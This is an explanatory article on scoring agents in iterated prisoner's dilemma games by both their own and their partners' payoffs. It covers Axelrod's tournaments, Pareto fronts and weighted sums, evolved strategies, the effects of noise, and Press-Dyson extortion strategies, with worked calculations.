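# Scoring AI agents on their own and others' payoffs in mixed-motive games

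## Why one payoff score is not enough in a mixed-motive game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. A player's payoff is the number that measures how well it did. In some games, every player gets the same payoff, so they all have reason to help one another. In others, such as chess, one side can gain only what the other loses. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller both gain from a sale, but each extra pound on the price goes from the buyer to the seller.

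Researchers use mixed-motive games to test artificial agents, which range from programs of a few lines to large language models that negotiate or run simulated businesses. The simplest way to score an agent is by the payoff it earns. That is enough in chess, where one player's result determines the other's. In a mixed-motive game, an agent can earn more by creating value with its partners or by taking value from them, and its payoff can be the same in both cases. Many assessments therefore also record what the partners earned, how the players divided the combined payoff, and how the agent behaved during the game.

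### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard small example of a mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates it with caps. Bill has a blue cap but prefers red, Rose has a red cap but prefers blue, and each would most like to have both. Each can give their cap to the other (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his cap, and the same is true for Rose, but both would rather swap caps than keep their own.

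Most research on the game uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, the player's payoff comes first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better move in either case. If both players reason this way, they end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome at which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone.

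This game is a standard prisoner's dilemma because its payoffs meet the two conditions Akin (2013) gives in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. T is the payoff for defecting alone (5), R for both cooperating (3), P for both defecting (1) and S for cooperating alone (0). The second condition ensures that two cooperators create the largest total, 6 points, compared with 5 when one player defects and 2 when both do.

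With the same payoffs, cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's own score by 2 points and raises the partner's by 3 if the partner cooperates. If the partner defects, it lowers the player's score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 4. Defecting therefore always takes more from the partner than it gains for the defector, but the defector's own payoff does not reflect the partner's loss.

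### Repetition and tit for tat

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on what the other did before. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) calls the prospect of further rounds the "shadow of the future" and argues that it can support cooperation even among egoists, provided they do not know when the game will end. His standard example is tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the partner's previous move.

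How much a player must value future rounds for cooperation to be worthwhile depends on how its partner punishes defection. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates this with a discount factor γ, the present value of a point that arrives one round later. A partner playing grim trigger cooperates until the player defects once, then defects forever. Cooperating with it forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting brings 5 points now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection once γ reaches 1/2. Tit for tat punishes each defection for only one round, so a player can try alternating between defection and cooperation for payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Alternating is worth more than steady cooperation until γ reaches 2/3.

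Repetition makes cooperation a possible stable result, but not the only one. A player who always defects can hold its partner to 1 point a round and no lower. Garrido-Merchán shows that, for sufficiently patient players, every feasible pair of average payoffs above that floor can result from an equilibrium of the repeated game. These pairs include 3 points each, but also 4.3 for one player and 1.01 for the other. Knowing that two agents reached an equilibrium is therefore not very informative, and preferring one equilibrium to another requires a separate criterion, such as fairness or the total payoff.

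*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a tournament of computer programs, most of them submitted by experts in game theory. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself (self-play) and a program that chose at random. Tit for tat won with the highest total payoff. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries for a second tournament, described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). It drew 62 entrants, and tit for tat won again.

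Tit for tat won the tournaments by collecting many good joint results, without finishing ahead of a single partner. Akin's algebra shows that, with these payoffs, a player's lead at the end of a match is 5 points for every round in which it alone defected, minus 5 for every round in which its partner alone defected. Tit for tat defects against a cooperating partner only after that partner has defected against it, so it can only tie or finish 5 points behind.

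### Own score and others' score

An agent's own score is the payoff it earns, summed or averaged over its games. The others' score is what its partners earn in those games. The panel is the set of partners the agent meets.

In this example, the panel consists of a program that always cooperates, one that plays tit for tat and one that always defects. Three agents follow the same three rules, one each, and play 100 rounds against every panel member. The table gives the agent's points first and the partner's second.

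| Agent | With always cooperate | With tit for tat | With always defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 500, 0 | 104, 99 | 100, 100 | **704, 199** |
| Tit for tat | 300, 300 | 300, 300 | 99, 104 | **699, 704** |
| Always cooperate | 300, 300 | 300, 300 | 0, 500 | **600, 1,100** |

Always defect earns 5 in the first round, while tit for tat cooperates and earns nothing. Tit for tat then copies the defection, and both earn 1 in each of the remaining 99 rounds, which gives the entry of 104 for always defect and 99 for tit for tat.

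Always defect ranks first by own score, with 704 points to tit for tat's 699, a difference of less than 1%. But tit for tat's partners total 704 points, more than three times the 199 points of always defect's partners. The two strategies' own scores are close because two large differences nearly cancel. Always defect gains 200 points more than tit for tat does from the unconditional cooperator by exploiting it, which means gaining payoff at the expense of a partner who cooperates. It earns 196 points less with the tit for tat player, who retaliates, and 1 point more against the other defector, which leaves it 5 points ahead.

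Plotting each agent's own score against others' scores clearly separates the three agents. Always defect and tit for tat earn nearly the same score for themselves, but others score higher when playing with tit for tat. Others score highest with always cooperate, which earns a noticeably lower score for itself.

A pair of scores does not always yield a winner, so comparisons on the plane rely on a weaker relation, Pareto dominance. In the definition that *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) uses, one result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other available result dominates. (This has nothing to do with the sense in which defection "dominates" cooperation as a move, which concerns one player's payoff only.)

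If the assessor wants both scores high, all three agents lie on the Pareto front, because no agent beats another on both. Switching from always defect to tit for tat lowers the agent's own score by 5 points and raises the others' score by 505. Switching from tit for tat to always cooperate lowers its own score by another 99 points and raises the others' score by another 396.

An assessor might instead want others' score to be low. Akin points out that in evolution, and in tournaments that imitate it, success depends on how a player does compared with its competitors, whereas classical game theory assumes each player cares only about the size of its own payoff. Always defect has the highest own score and the lowest others' score, so under this preference it dominates both rivals and is alone on the front. The scores haven't changed, only the preferred direction on one axis, so readers can't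 interpret a front unless its author states that direction.

A high score for others doesn't prove good conduct either. The partners of a program that always cooperates earn 396 more points than the partners of tit for tat, and all of those points go to the program that always defects.

### Weighing one score against the other

An assessor who needs a single winner can combine the two scores as own + w × others, where w is how many points of own score one point of others' score is worth. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1, to turn a problem with several objectives into a problem with one.

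Always defect and tit for tat tie when 704 + 199w = 699 + 704w, which gives w = 5/505, or about 0.01. Tit for tat and always cooperate tie when 699 + 704w = 600 + 1,100w, which gives w = 99/396, or exactly 0.25. Always defect therefore scores highest for weights below about 0.01, tit for tat for weights between about 0.01 and 0.25, and always cooperate for weights above 0.25. The 0.25 threshold follows directly from the payoff matrix. Tit for tat and always cooperate behave differently in only 99 rounds, all against the defector, and in each of those rounds cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 4.

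Someone who values a partner's point at even a fiftieth of the agent's own would therefore rank tit for tat above always defect. At w = 1, the sum is the total payoff of all players, which is the simplest welfare function (a rule that turns all players' payoffs into one number). Always cooperate then scores highest with 1,700 points, followed by tit for tat with 1,403 and always defect with 903. At w = −1, the sum is the agent's margin over its partners, and always defect scores highest with 505, followed by tit for tat with −5 and always cooperate with −500.

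A fourth agent, the prober, shows a limitation of weighted sums. It defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. If its partner still cooperates in the second round, the prober defects for the rest of the match. Otherwise it cooperates again in the third round and then plays tit for tat. Against the original panel, it scores 498 points to the unconditional cooperator's 3, ties with tit for tat at 299 each, and loses to always defect by 98 to 108. In total, the prober scores 895 and its partners score 410.

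The prober beats always defect on both scores, which removes always defect from the front. Whether an agent is on the front always depends on which other agents were entered. Similarly, for learned behaviour, *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers generally cannot find the true set of Pareto-optimal policies in complex problems and instead build a finite approximation to it.

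Tit for tat stays on the front, since the prober leaves its partners with far less and always cooperate earns far less itself. But no weight now selects tit for tat, because the prober has the highest weighted sum for every w from 0 to about 0.43 and always cooperate has the highest for larger w. On the plane, tit for tat lies in a dent, below the straight line from the prober to always cooperate, and a weighted sum can pick only points on the outer edge. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general result that trying all the weights recovers a convex front, which has no dents, while a front with dents needs a specially designed procedure.

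This is one reason to publish the whole front and leave the choice to the reader. Another is that the weight is a value judgement. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the two approaches and notes that a utility function usefully narrows the options, but someone must specify it in advance. A front may contain too many results to be much help. Some researchers reduce it to a single number, its hypervolume, which is the area or volume of outcomes that the results dominate, measured from a fixed reference point.

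Axelrod's first tournament shows how counting partners' payoffs can separate two programs that scored almost the same. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores, with each program's earnings in the rows and its partners' earnings against it in the columns. Tit for tat averaged 504 points a match and its partners 506. The runner-up averaged 500, less than 1% behind, but its partners averaged 454. Much of that gap comes from weak opponents. Against the random program, the runner-up scored 573 points and the random program 142, while tit for tat scored 441 and the random program 442.

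When both scores are to be maximised, tit for tat dominates the runner-up and 11 of the other programs. Only three programs are on the front: tit for tat, the third-place program (486 for itself, 514 for its partners) and the random program, which came last in the tournament with 276 but left its partners 524. Being on the front therefore does not show that a program is skilled. The front excludes the programs that did worse on both scores, and choosing among the rest takes judgement.

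Ranking agents by matches won gives yet another order. In the analysis by Rapoport and colleagues, the program with the most wins, 12, had come eleventh on points, and tit for tat came last because it won no matches. The correlation between the rankings by wins and by points was about −0.1. A win depends only on the difference between the two players' scores, so counting wins rewards an agent as much for lowering its partner's score as for raising its own. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports the same mismatch between wins and points among 176 strategies. Always defect was among the strategies that won the most matches, about 162 of 175. None of the 15 top scorers were among the 15 strategies with the most wins.

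### How the panel shapes the score

If a second tit for tat player replaces the unconditional cooperator in the three-agent example's panel, tit for tat still scores 699 and always cooperate still scores 600, because both earn 300 from either kind of partner. Always defect falls from 704 to 308 because it can no longer exploit the cooperator. Its partners now earn 298, so both rivals dominate it when the aim is to maximise others' score, and no positive weight can make it the winner. The prober drops from 895 to 696, three points behind tit for tat. An agent's own score therefore depends on the panel as well as the agent, and replacing one partner in three can change a ranking by own score even when the agents being ranked stay the same.

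Axelrod's results depended in the same way on which programs entered. The eight best programs in the first tournament were all "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect. They earned nearly the same scores against one another, so their ranking depended largely on how they scored against two lower-placed programs, which Axelrod called kingmakers. When Rapoport and colleagues matched the eight nice programs only against one another, tit for tat tied for last place.

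Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code of the entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random draws. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate relative of it, which had originally finished third, won 31%. Tit for tat's original victory was therefore likely, but not certain, against that field. The field suited tit for tat because its members cooperated in 75% of their moves, and many entrants, who knew how the first tournament had gone, had written programs to resemble tit for tat or cooperate with it.

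Knight and colleagues then added 209 strategies from a modern software library, bringing the panel to 272. Strategies that computers had tuned by trial and error took most of the top places, and the best of the 1980 entries, the same relative of tit for tat, came sixteenth. The new leaders cooperate with one another and appear to exploit weaker strategies. Changing the panel therefore changed both which strategy won and what kind of behaviour earned a high own score.

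Testing against a larger panel of opponents helps, but it does not produce a score that holds in all conditions. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 45,600 tournaments among random selections from 195 strategies. Some tournaments had random errors in the moves and some had uncertain length. No strategy did well in all the conditions. They note that earlier claims to have found the best strategy often relied on a few hand-picked opponents, sometimes little more than variants of tit for tat.

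## Prisoner's dilemma players evolved on two scores

Researchers can use a player's own score and its opponents' scores to search for new strategies as well as to grade finished ones. Mittal and Deb (2009), in *Optimal Strategies of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Problem for Multiple Conflicting Objectives*, searched for strategies that earned a lot for themselves and left little for their opponents. Finocchiaro and Mathias (2020), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the same method but reversed or replaced the aim of leaving opponents little. Both teams compared the results with strategies evolved on their own score alone.

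The searches used genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidates, in this case strategies. In each generation, the algorithm makes new candidates by combining parts of two old ones (crossover) and changing a few details at random (mutation). It then tests the candidates and keeps the best.

### Strategies of 70 bits and their 16 opponents

Mittal and Deb used an encoding introduced by Axelrod, in which a strategy's move depends on the last three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. A strategy has one bit for each history, 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection. A match begins without any history, so six more bits supply an imaginary one, two for each round. Tit for tat is one of these 70-bit strings. It has a 0 for the 32 histories in which the partner cooperated in the last round and a 1 for the other 32, and its imaginary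 history ends with the partner cooperating. There are 2<sup>70</sup> strings, about 10<sup>21</sup>, far too many to test one by one.

Each candidate played 150 rounds against each of 16 fixed programs, whose rules Finocchiaro and Mathias list. With the usual payoffs, two players who always cooperate earn 450 points each and two who always defect earn 150 each. Six of the programs ignore their partner's moves: always cooperate, always defect, a random player and three that repeat a fixed pattern. The other ten respond to their partner. They include tit for tat and several of its variants, and a "spiteful" player that never cooperates again after one defection. Another, Pavlov, cooperates in the first round and then defects only if the two players' previous moves differed. Two others are "majority" players. The soft one cooperates as long as its partner has cooperated at least as often as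 it has defected, and the hard one requires more cooperation than defection.

The following table shows the results of three simple strategies against four of the programs, calculated from these rules. The player's points are listed before the program's.

| Opponent | Always cooperating | Always defecting | Alternating, cooperation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 450, 450 | 750, 0 | 600, 225 |
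| Tit for tat | 450, 450 | 154, 149 | 378, 373 |
| Pavlov | 450, 450 | 450, 75 | 341, 336 |
| Soft majority | 450, 450 | 154, 149 | 600, 225 |

No single column is best in every row. To earn a high average, a strategy must treat different opponents differently, and it can use only the previous three rounds to tell them apart. A player's own score also doesn't distinguish between some choices. Against Pavlov, a player earns 450 points whether it always cooperates or always defects, but Pavlov earns 450 if the player cooperates and 75 if it defects.

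### How NSGA-II selects strategies

With two objectives, the algorithm needs a rule for deciding which candidates are best. Mittal and Deb used NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II), which Deb, Pratap and colleagues had designed for problems with multiple objectives (*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, 2002).

The algorithm first pools the current population with its offspring, so that a good old strategy can survive alongside the new ones. For each strategy in the pool, it counts how many others dominate it. Strategies with a count of zero form the first front. The algorithm sets these aside, and the second front consists of the strategies that no other remaining strategy dominates. It repeats this step until every strategy belongs to a front.

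The pool is twice as large as the population, so NSGA-II discards half of it. It admits whole fronts in order, starting with the first, until one does not fit. It fills the remaining places with the strategies in the least crowded parts of that front. To measure crowding, it takes the gap between a strategy's two neighbours on each objective, divides it by the full range of that objective and adds up the results to get a crowding distance. The strategies at the ends of a front have only one neighbour, so the algorithm assigns them an infinite distance and selects them first. This rule preserves diversity, and one run produces a range of compromises between the objectives.

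The four agents from the earlier example can serve as a small pool. Always defect scored 704 and its partners 199, the prober 895 and 410, tit for tat 699 and 704, and always cooperate 600 and 1,100. If the aim is a high own score and a low score for others, always defect and the prober form the first front, tit for tat the second and always cooperate the third. If the algorithm has room for only two agents, it keeps always defect and the prober.

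If the goal is instead a high score for others, the first front contains the prober, tit for tat and always cooperate. Only two can stay, and NSGA-II drops tit for tat because it lies between the other two. Tit for tat would probably have survived in a larger population, since NSGA-II drops strategies from the middle of a front only when it runs out of places.

The strategy with the highest own score is always at one end of the first front, so NSGA-II can explore strategies with lower own scores without losing it.

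### What the two-objective search found

Against the 16 opponents, tit for tat averaged 387 points a match. It always finishes level with its opponent or 5 points behind, so its opponents must have averaged between 387 and 392. When Mittal and Deb evolved strategies on own score alone, the resulting strategy scored 446 points and its opponents scored 244. The two-objective run produced a strategy that scored about 451, while its opponents scored 214. The paper's results table gives 455 and 227 instead, but with either pair of figures, this strategy scored higher than the one evolved on own score alone, and its opponents scored lower.

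The strategy's average score of 451 is almost exactly what each of two steady cooperators would earn, but much of it came from rounds in which the strategy alone defected. Each of those rounds earned it 5 points more than its opponent, so its average lead of 237 points requires at least 47 such rounds out of 150. The two players' average scores also imply that both cooperated in at most 56 rounds of an average match.

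Mittal and Deb then examined what the strategies on the front had in common. They see this as an advantage of the method, because a search for a single winner gives only one strategy to study. The strategies kept up mutual cooperation with tit for tat, against which defecting loses more points than it gains. They exploited the majority players by cooperating just often enough to keep them cooperating. In the table above, alternating between cooperation and defection against soft majority earns 600 points and leaves the majority player with 225.

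These habits depend on a few of the 70 bits. Mittal and Deb found that changing one bit of a strategy with an own score of 448 lowered the score to 361, and changing a different bit instead lowered it to 370. Both scores are below tit for tat's 387. A single bit can matter this much because some histories occur often. For example, the bit for three rounds of mutual cooperation determines whether a strategy keeps cooperating with every partner that has cooperated so far. Changing the bits for histories that rarely occur has little effect.

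Minimising only the opponents' score led to strategies that play like always defect. Based on the rules of the 16 programs, always defect would average roughly 290 points and its opponents roughly 115. The strategy with the best own score on the front would average about 160 points more than that, and its opponents about 100 more. Even in a search that penalises opponents' points, a player with a high own score has to let some opponents score well.

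### Why a second objective can raise the first

Counting the opponents' points does not change the highest own score that a 70-bit strategy can reach against these opponents. A perfect search for own score would find that maximum, so adding a second objective can raise own score only by making an imperfect search work better.

Researchers in other fields add objectives for this reason. *Multi-Objectivizing Software Configuration Tuning (for a single performance concern)* (2021) explains that a search with one objective can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the result worse even though better solutions exist. With a second objective, solutions that perform similarly on the first can become incomparable, so the algorithm keeps more of them, which can help it escape. The added objective does not have to be valuable in itself, and some researchers have used an artificial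 one with little relevance to the problem.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the second objective could preserve a strategy that exploits weak opponents well but fails to cooperate with tit for tat. A search on own score alone might discard this strategy for scoring too low. NSGA-II can keep it because its opponents also score low, and crossover can later combine its useful bits with those of a strategy that does cooperate with tit for tat. This is a plausible explanation for Mittal and Deb's result, though the gain is only 5 points, or 9 by the figures in the table, which is 1% to 2% of the own score.

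Mittal and Deb also tried a single objective, own score minus opponents' score. The resulting own score was only 370, less than tit for tat earns. Under this objective, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally good, since 450 points each and 150 points each both give a difference of zero. Against tit for tat, always defecting gives a lead of 5 points and steady cooperation gives none, so maximising the difference means giving up 296 points of own score for that lead. Doing this against four of the 16 opponents would lower the average own score by 74 points. The actual drop from the best two-objective strategy was 81 points.

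If the scores are kept separate, neither 450 for both players nor 154 against 149 dominates the other, so NSGA-II can keep strategies of both kinds. This is a practical reason to treat the scores as two objectives. The difference between the scores is a weighted sum in which the opponent's score has a fixed weight of −1, and here that weight steers the search away from the strategies with the highest own scores.

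Axelrod advised players not to be envious, meaning that they should pursue a high score without trying to beat their partner. Finocchiaro and Mathias point out that Mittal and Deb's two objectives do not follow this advice. Evidence from larger tournaments is mixed. Glynatsi and colleagues found that tournament winners tended to be "a little bit envious", but less envious than strategies built to extort their partners.

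Harper and colleagues trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, with each strategy's own score as the only objective. In the subsequent tournament, the 11 strategies with the highest median scores had all been trained this way. The best of them never defected first. They cooperated with strong opponents and quickly retaliated against weaker ones that tried to defect. Harper and colleagues suggest that harsh retaliators among the training opponents may have steered the search away from extortion. A search on own score alone can therefore produce cooperative behaviour if cooperating with the training opponents leads to higher scores.

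Mittal and Deb's scores do not measure good conduct, whether or not the second objective helped their search. Their best strategy earned about 64 points more than tit for tat, but its opponents earned at least 173 points less than tit for tat's opponents did. Mittal and Deb's front counts the opponents' loss as an improvement, so it favours the evolved strategy. If an assessor instead values an opponent's point at half of the player's own, tit for tat scores higher on either of the paper's two sets of figures.

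### Replacing a low opponents' score with cooperation

Finocchiaro and Mathias asked whether strategies evolved to favor cooperation could compete with strategies evolved to be selfish when each was judged by its own score. They defined four pairs of objectives.

| Name | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | High own score | Low opponents' score |
| Communal | High own score | High opponents' score |
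| Cooperative | High own score | Many rounds of mutual cooperation |
| Selfless | High opponents' score | Many rounds of mutual cooperation |

Mittal and Deb used the same selfish pair of objectives. For comparison, Finocchiaro and Mathias also evolved strategies on one objective at a time, either a high score for the player or the smallest possible gap between the player's score and the opponent's. The second objective depends only on the gap, so 150 points each is as good as 450 points each.

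Mutual cooperation differs from the other objectives because it counts moves instead of points. The communal and cooperative pairs therefore score a player very differently when it cooperates and its partner defects. That round gives the partner 5 points, which raises the opponents' score more than mutual cooperation would, but it adds nothing to the count of mutual cooperation.

The experiment used four encodings because an encoding can make some kinds of behaviour easier to evolve than others. The first was Mittal and Deb's 70-bit string. The second was a shorter table with 8 entries, one for each possible sequence of the opponent's last three moves. The third used the same 8 entries but stored a probability of cooperating in each. The fourth was a finite state machine with 16 states, in which the current state and the opponent's last move determine the next move and the next state.

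There were also two training sets. Some populations evolved against 17 fixed programs. Sixteen were Mittal and Deb's, and the other was Gradual, a relative of tit for tat that answers the opponent's nth defection with n defections and then cooperates twice. Other populations evolved against their own members. Six objectives or pairs of objectives, four encodings and two training sets made 48 types of evolved player.

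Finocchiaro and Mathias ran 32 training runs of 5,000 generations each for every combination of encoding, training set and kind of objective (single or paired). Players with different objectives played each other, but crossover and selection took place only among players with the same objectives, so a selfless player, for example, never had to score more for itself than a selfish one to survive.

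The final tournaments included the 48 evolved types and the 17 fixed programs, with ten players of each type. Every player played 150 rounds against each player of the other 64 types. Finocchiaro and Mathias repeated the tournament 1,000 times with new random draws of the evolved players and ranked the types only by the average of their players' own scores.

Cooperative types took six of the top 15 places, including first. Only 8 of the 65 types were cooperative, so a random draw of 15 would have contained about two of them on average. The first-place type used the 70-bit encoding and had evolved against its own population. Mutual cooperation helped when combined with own score, but training on it alone produced such poor results that Finocchiaro and Mathias left them out.

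The encoding also had a large effect. The two lookup tables generally did better than the other encodings, and the finite state machines fell well behind on average, though the best of them were more competitive. When Finocchiaro and Mathias ran a separate tournament for each encoding, with players trained against the fixed programs, the cooperative type won two of the four and came fourth in another. Communal players also finished near the top in several. The cooperative pair therefore had an advantage in these tests, though not a uniform one.

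The name "cooperative" describes the objectives a player evolved under and may not describe how it behaved in the tournament, because of how the finalists were chosen. For each objective or pair of objectives, Finocchiaro and Mathias collected the top 20 players from each of 32 runs, 640 in all, and kept the 160 with the highest own scores as candidates for the tournaments. A front evolved on own score and mutual cooperation can include both players that cooperate a lot and players that earn more by cooperating less, and selecting by own score favours the latter.

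The tournaments ranked types only by their own scores. The rankings support the claim that valuing cooperation during training can lead to a high own score. They do not show whether cooperative types were also better partners, which would require ranking types by their opponents' scores as well.

The choice of measure had already affected which players won in a short earlier version of the work. *Social Trends in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Finocchiaro and Mathias, 2017) evolved players on the same four pairs of objectives and judged each player by its own pair. The selfless players typically did best by that standard, but their pair is much easier to satisfy than the others. Always cooperating gives most opponents a high score and also produces mutual cooperation whenever the opponent is willing. A selfish player's two objectives often conflict, since a high score for itself usually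 requires some opponents to do well too. These differences make it hard to compare players with different pairs by how well they met their own objectives.

### The opponents behind both results

Mittal and Deb's strategies evolved against the same 16 programs later used to test them. Six of these programs ignore their partner's moves, which makes them especially rewarding to exploit. A player that always defects against these six averages 450 points a match, while they average 75. If six copies of tit for tat replaced them, a good strategy could still earn 450, but only by cooperating, and its partners would also earn 450 instead of 75.

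In their 2017 experiments, Finocchiaro and Mathias partly checked for this problem by evolving players against 15 of the 16 programs and testing the best on the one left out. They concluded that the players had learned specific patterns of behaviour. The check is only partial because the program left out comes from the same small collection, which contains several close relatives of tit for tat.

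The field in the 2020 tournaments was much larger, though the training objectives shaped it too. The cooperative, communal and selfless pairs account for 24 of the 65 types, so more than a third of the field had evolved under objectives that reward the opponent's score or mutual cooperation. Among such players, a strategy that cooperates readily can do well, but so can one that exploits them, and it is not obvious in advance which effect is larger. A field with fewer of these players could produce a different ranking.

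Changing the training opponents made less difference. Types trained against the fixed programs scored slightly higher than those trained against their own population, perhaps because the fixed programs were also in the final tournament. Finocchiaro and Mathias also added 30 or 120 unconditional defectors when training the players with 70-bit strings. No strategy can achieve mutual cooperation with a defector, so a large number of them might have weakened the cooperative objectives, but the defectors had no significant effect on ranks or average scores. The test changed the training opponents, while most opponents in the final tournaments still responded to the other player's moves.

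### Noise and evolved cooperation

The ranking changed more when players could make mistakes. Finocchiaro and Mathias repeated training and testing with noise that flipped each chosen move with 5% probability. The top five types were now all selfish, if "selfish" includes both the selfish pair and own score as a single objective.

Noise also weakens the case for adding a low opponents' score as a second objective to help the search. Without noise, players evolved on the selfish pair ranked above those evolved on own score alone, which agrees with Mittal and Deb's result. With noise, this order reversed for the 70-bit strings and the finite state machines.

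A calculation with tit for tat shows how a small error rate can do so much damage. With 5% noise, at least one of two players makes an error in almost 10% of rounds. If both play tit for tat, one accidental defection starts a series of alternating defections that lasts until another error changes the pattern. Over 150 rounds, each player can expect about 345 points, compared with 450 without noise. Noise also raises always defect's expected score against tit for tat from 154 points to about 202, because tit for tat sometimes cooperates by mistake or in response to an accidental cooperation. Against a tit for tat partner, the advantage of playing tit for tat over always defecting therefore falls from 296 points to about 143.

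Most of that loss comes from retaliation. A player that always intends to cooperate can expect about 422 points against tit for tat at the same error rate, because it does not retaliate against accidental defections. But such a player would score poorly against always defect. A strategy for noisy games needs to forgive accidents but still resist exploitation, which is harder to evolve than simple reciprocity.

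Finocchiaro and Mathias found that the effect of noise varied with the encoding. When players using the short lookup table trained against their own population, noise left their evolved decisions almost evenly split between cooperation and defection. The 70-bit strings lost less of their cooperation. Cooperative and communal finite state machines had done poorly without noise but withstood it better than their counterparts with other encodings.

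Larger tournaments also show that noise makes cooperation less rewarding. With 5% noise, the best average score in Harper and colleagues' tournament fell from 2.96 to 2.57 points a round, and the large group of strategies that had cooperated with one another broke up. A strategy that people had designed for noisy games came first, followed by two that had been trained on their own scores in noisy games. In Glynatsi and colleagues' tournaments, strategies that cooperated more tended to finish higher without noise and lower with noise of up to 10%. The correlation between cooperation and finishing position was about 0.3 in size in both cases, with opposite signs.

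Cooperation can nevertheless survive noise well above 5%. Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, simulated populations in which strategies spread according to the payoffs they earned. With 2% noise, players cooperated in about 81% of their moves, and cooperation held up until noise reached about 15%. Strategies with two rounds of memory made up 61% of the population. Such memory allows a player, for example, to retaliate only after two defections in a row, which avoids punishing most single errors.

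The lookup tables of Finocchiaro and Mathias could encode that rule too, so their result cannot be due to a lack of memory. The two experiments differ in how strategies arise and which opponents they face. A rule that forgives every isolated defection can also be exploited, because a partner who alternates between defection and cooperation earns 600 points to the forgiving player's 225. Whether forgiveness raises a player's score depends on how many other players do this.

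Strategies written by language models follow a similar pattern. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three styles of prompt. Each population started with 12 agents, four of each attitude, and evolved until only one attitude remained. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce. Adding 10% noise increased the share of runs that ended with only aggressive agents for every combination of model and prompt, from an average of about 13% to about 29%. That is still slightly below the one third expected if payoffs did not affect reproduction.

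## Extortion: strategies that fix how two players' payoffs relate

Mittal and Deb's evolved strategies exploited the habits of 16 particular opponents, but a player can also secure an advantage over an opponent it knows nothing about. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player who remembers only the last round can force a linear relation between its own long-run average payoff and its partner's. The partner's moves can change where on that line the two payoffs settle but cannot move them off it. Press and Dyson called these strategies zero-determinant because their proof sets a determinant to zero.

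An extortionate strategy forces the relation

own − P = χ(partner − P),

where P is the payoff for mutual defection (1 point with the usual payoffs) and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. If χ is 3, the player earns 3 points above P for every point above P that its partner earns.

### How one player can force the relation

A strategy with a memory of one round consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. The second column below shows Press and Dyson's example for χ = 3. The third column shows each probability minus the player's last move, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0.

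| Last round (player, partner) | Probability of cooperating | Change from last move | (own − 1) − 3(partner − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Cooperated, defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Defected, cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each change is 1/26 of the number to its right. Akin gives a short argument, credited to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, that this forces the relation. Adding up the changes over a match leaves only the difference between the player's probability of cooperating at the end and at the start. That difference is at most 1, so the average change per round approaches zero as the match gets longer. The average of the last column therefore approaches zero too, which means own − 1 = 3(partner − 1).

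This argument holds however the partner chooses its moves. A longer memory doesn't help the partner, because Press and Dyson prove that any strategy with a longer memory gives the same results against this player as some strategy that remembers one round.

Against a partner who always cooperates, only the outcomes in the first and third rows of the table can occur. The extortioner switches to defection after 2/13 of the rounds of mutual cooperation and switches back after 7/26 of the rounds in which it defected. The two switches are equally common when 7/11 of all rounds are mutual cooperation and the extortioner defects in the other 4/11. The extortioner then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73 points, and its partner averages (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91. Their gains above 1 point are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3 to 1.

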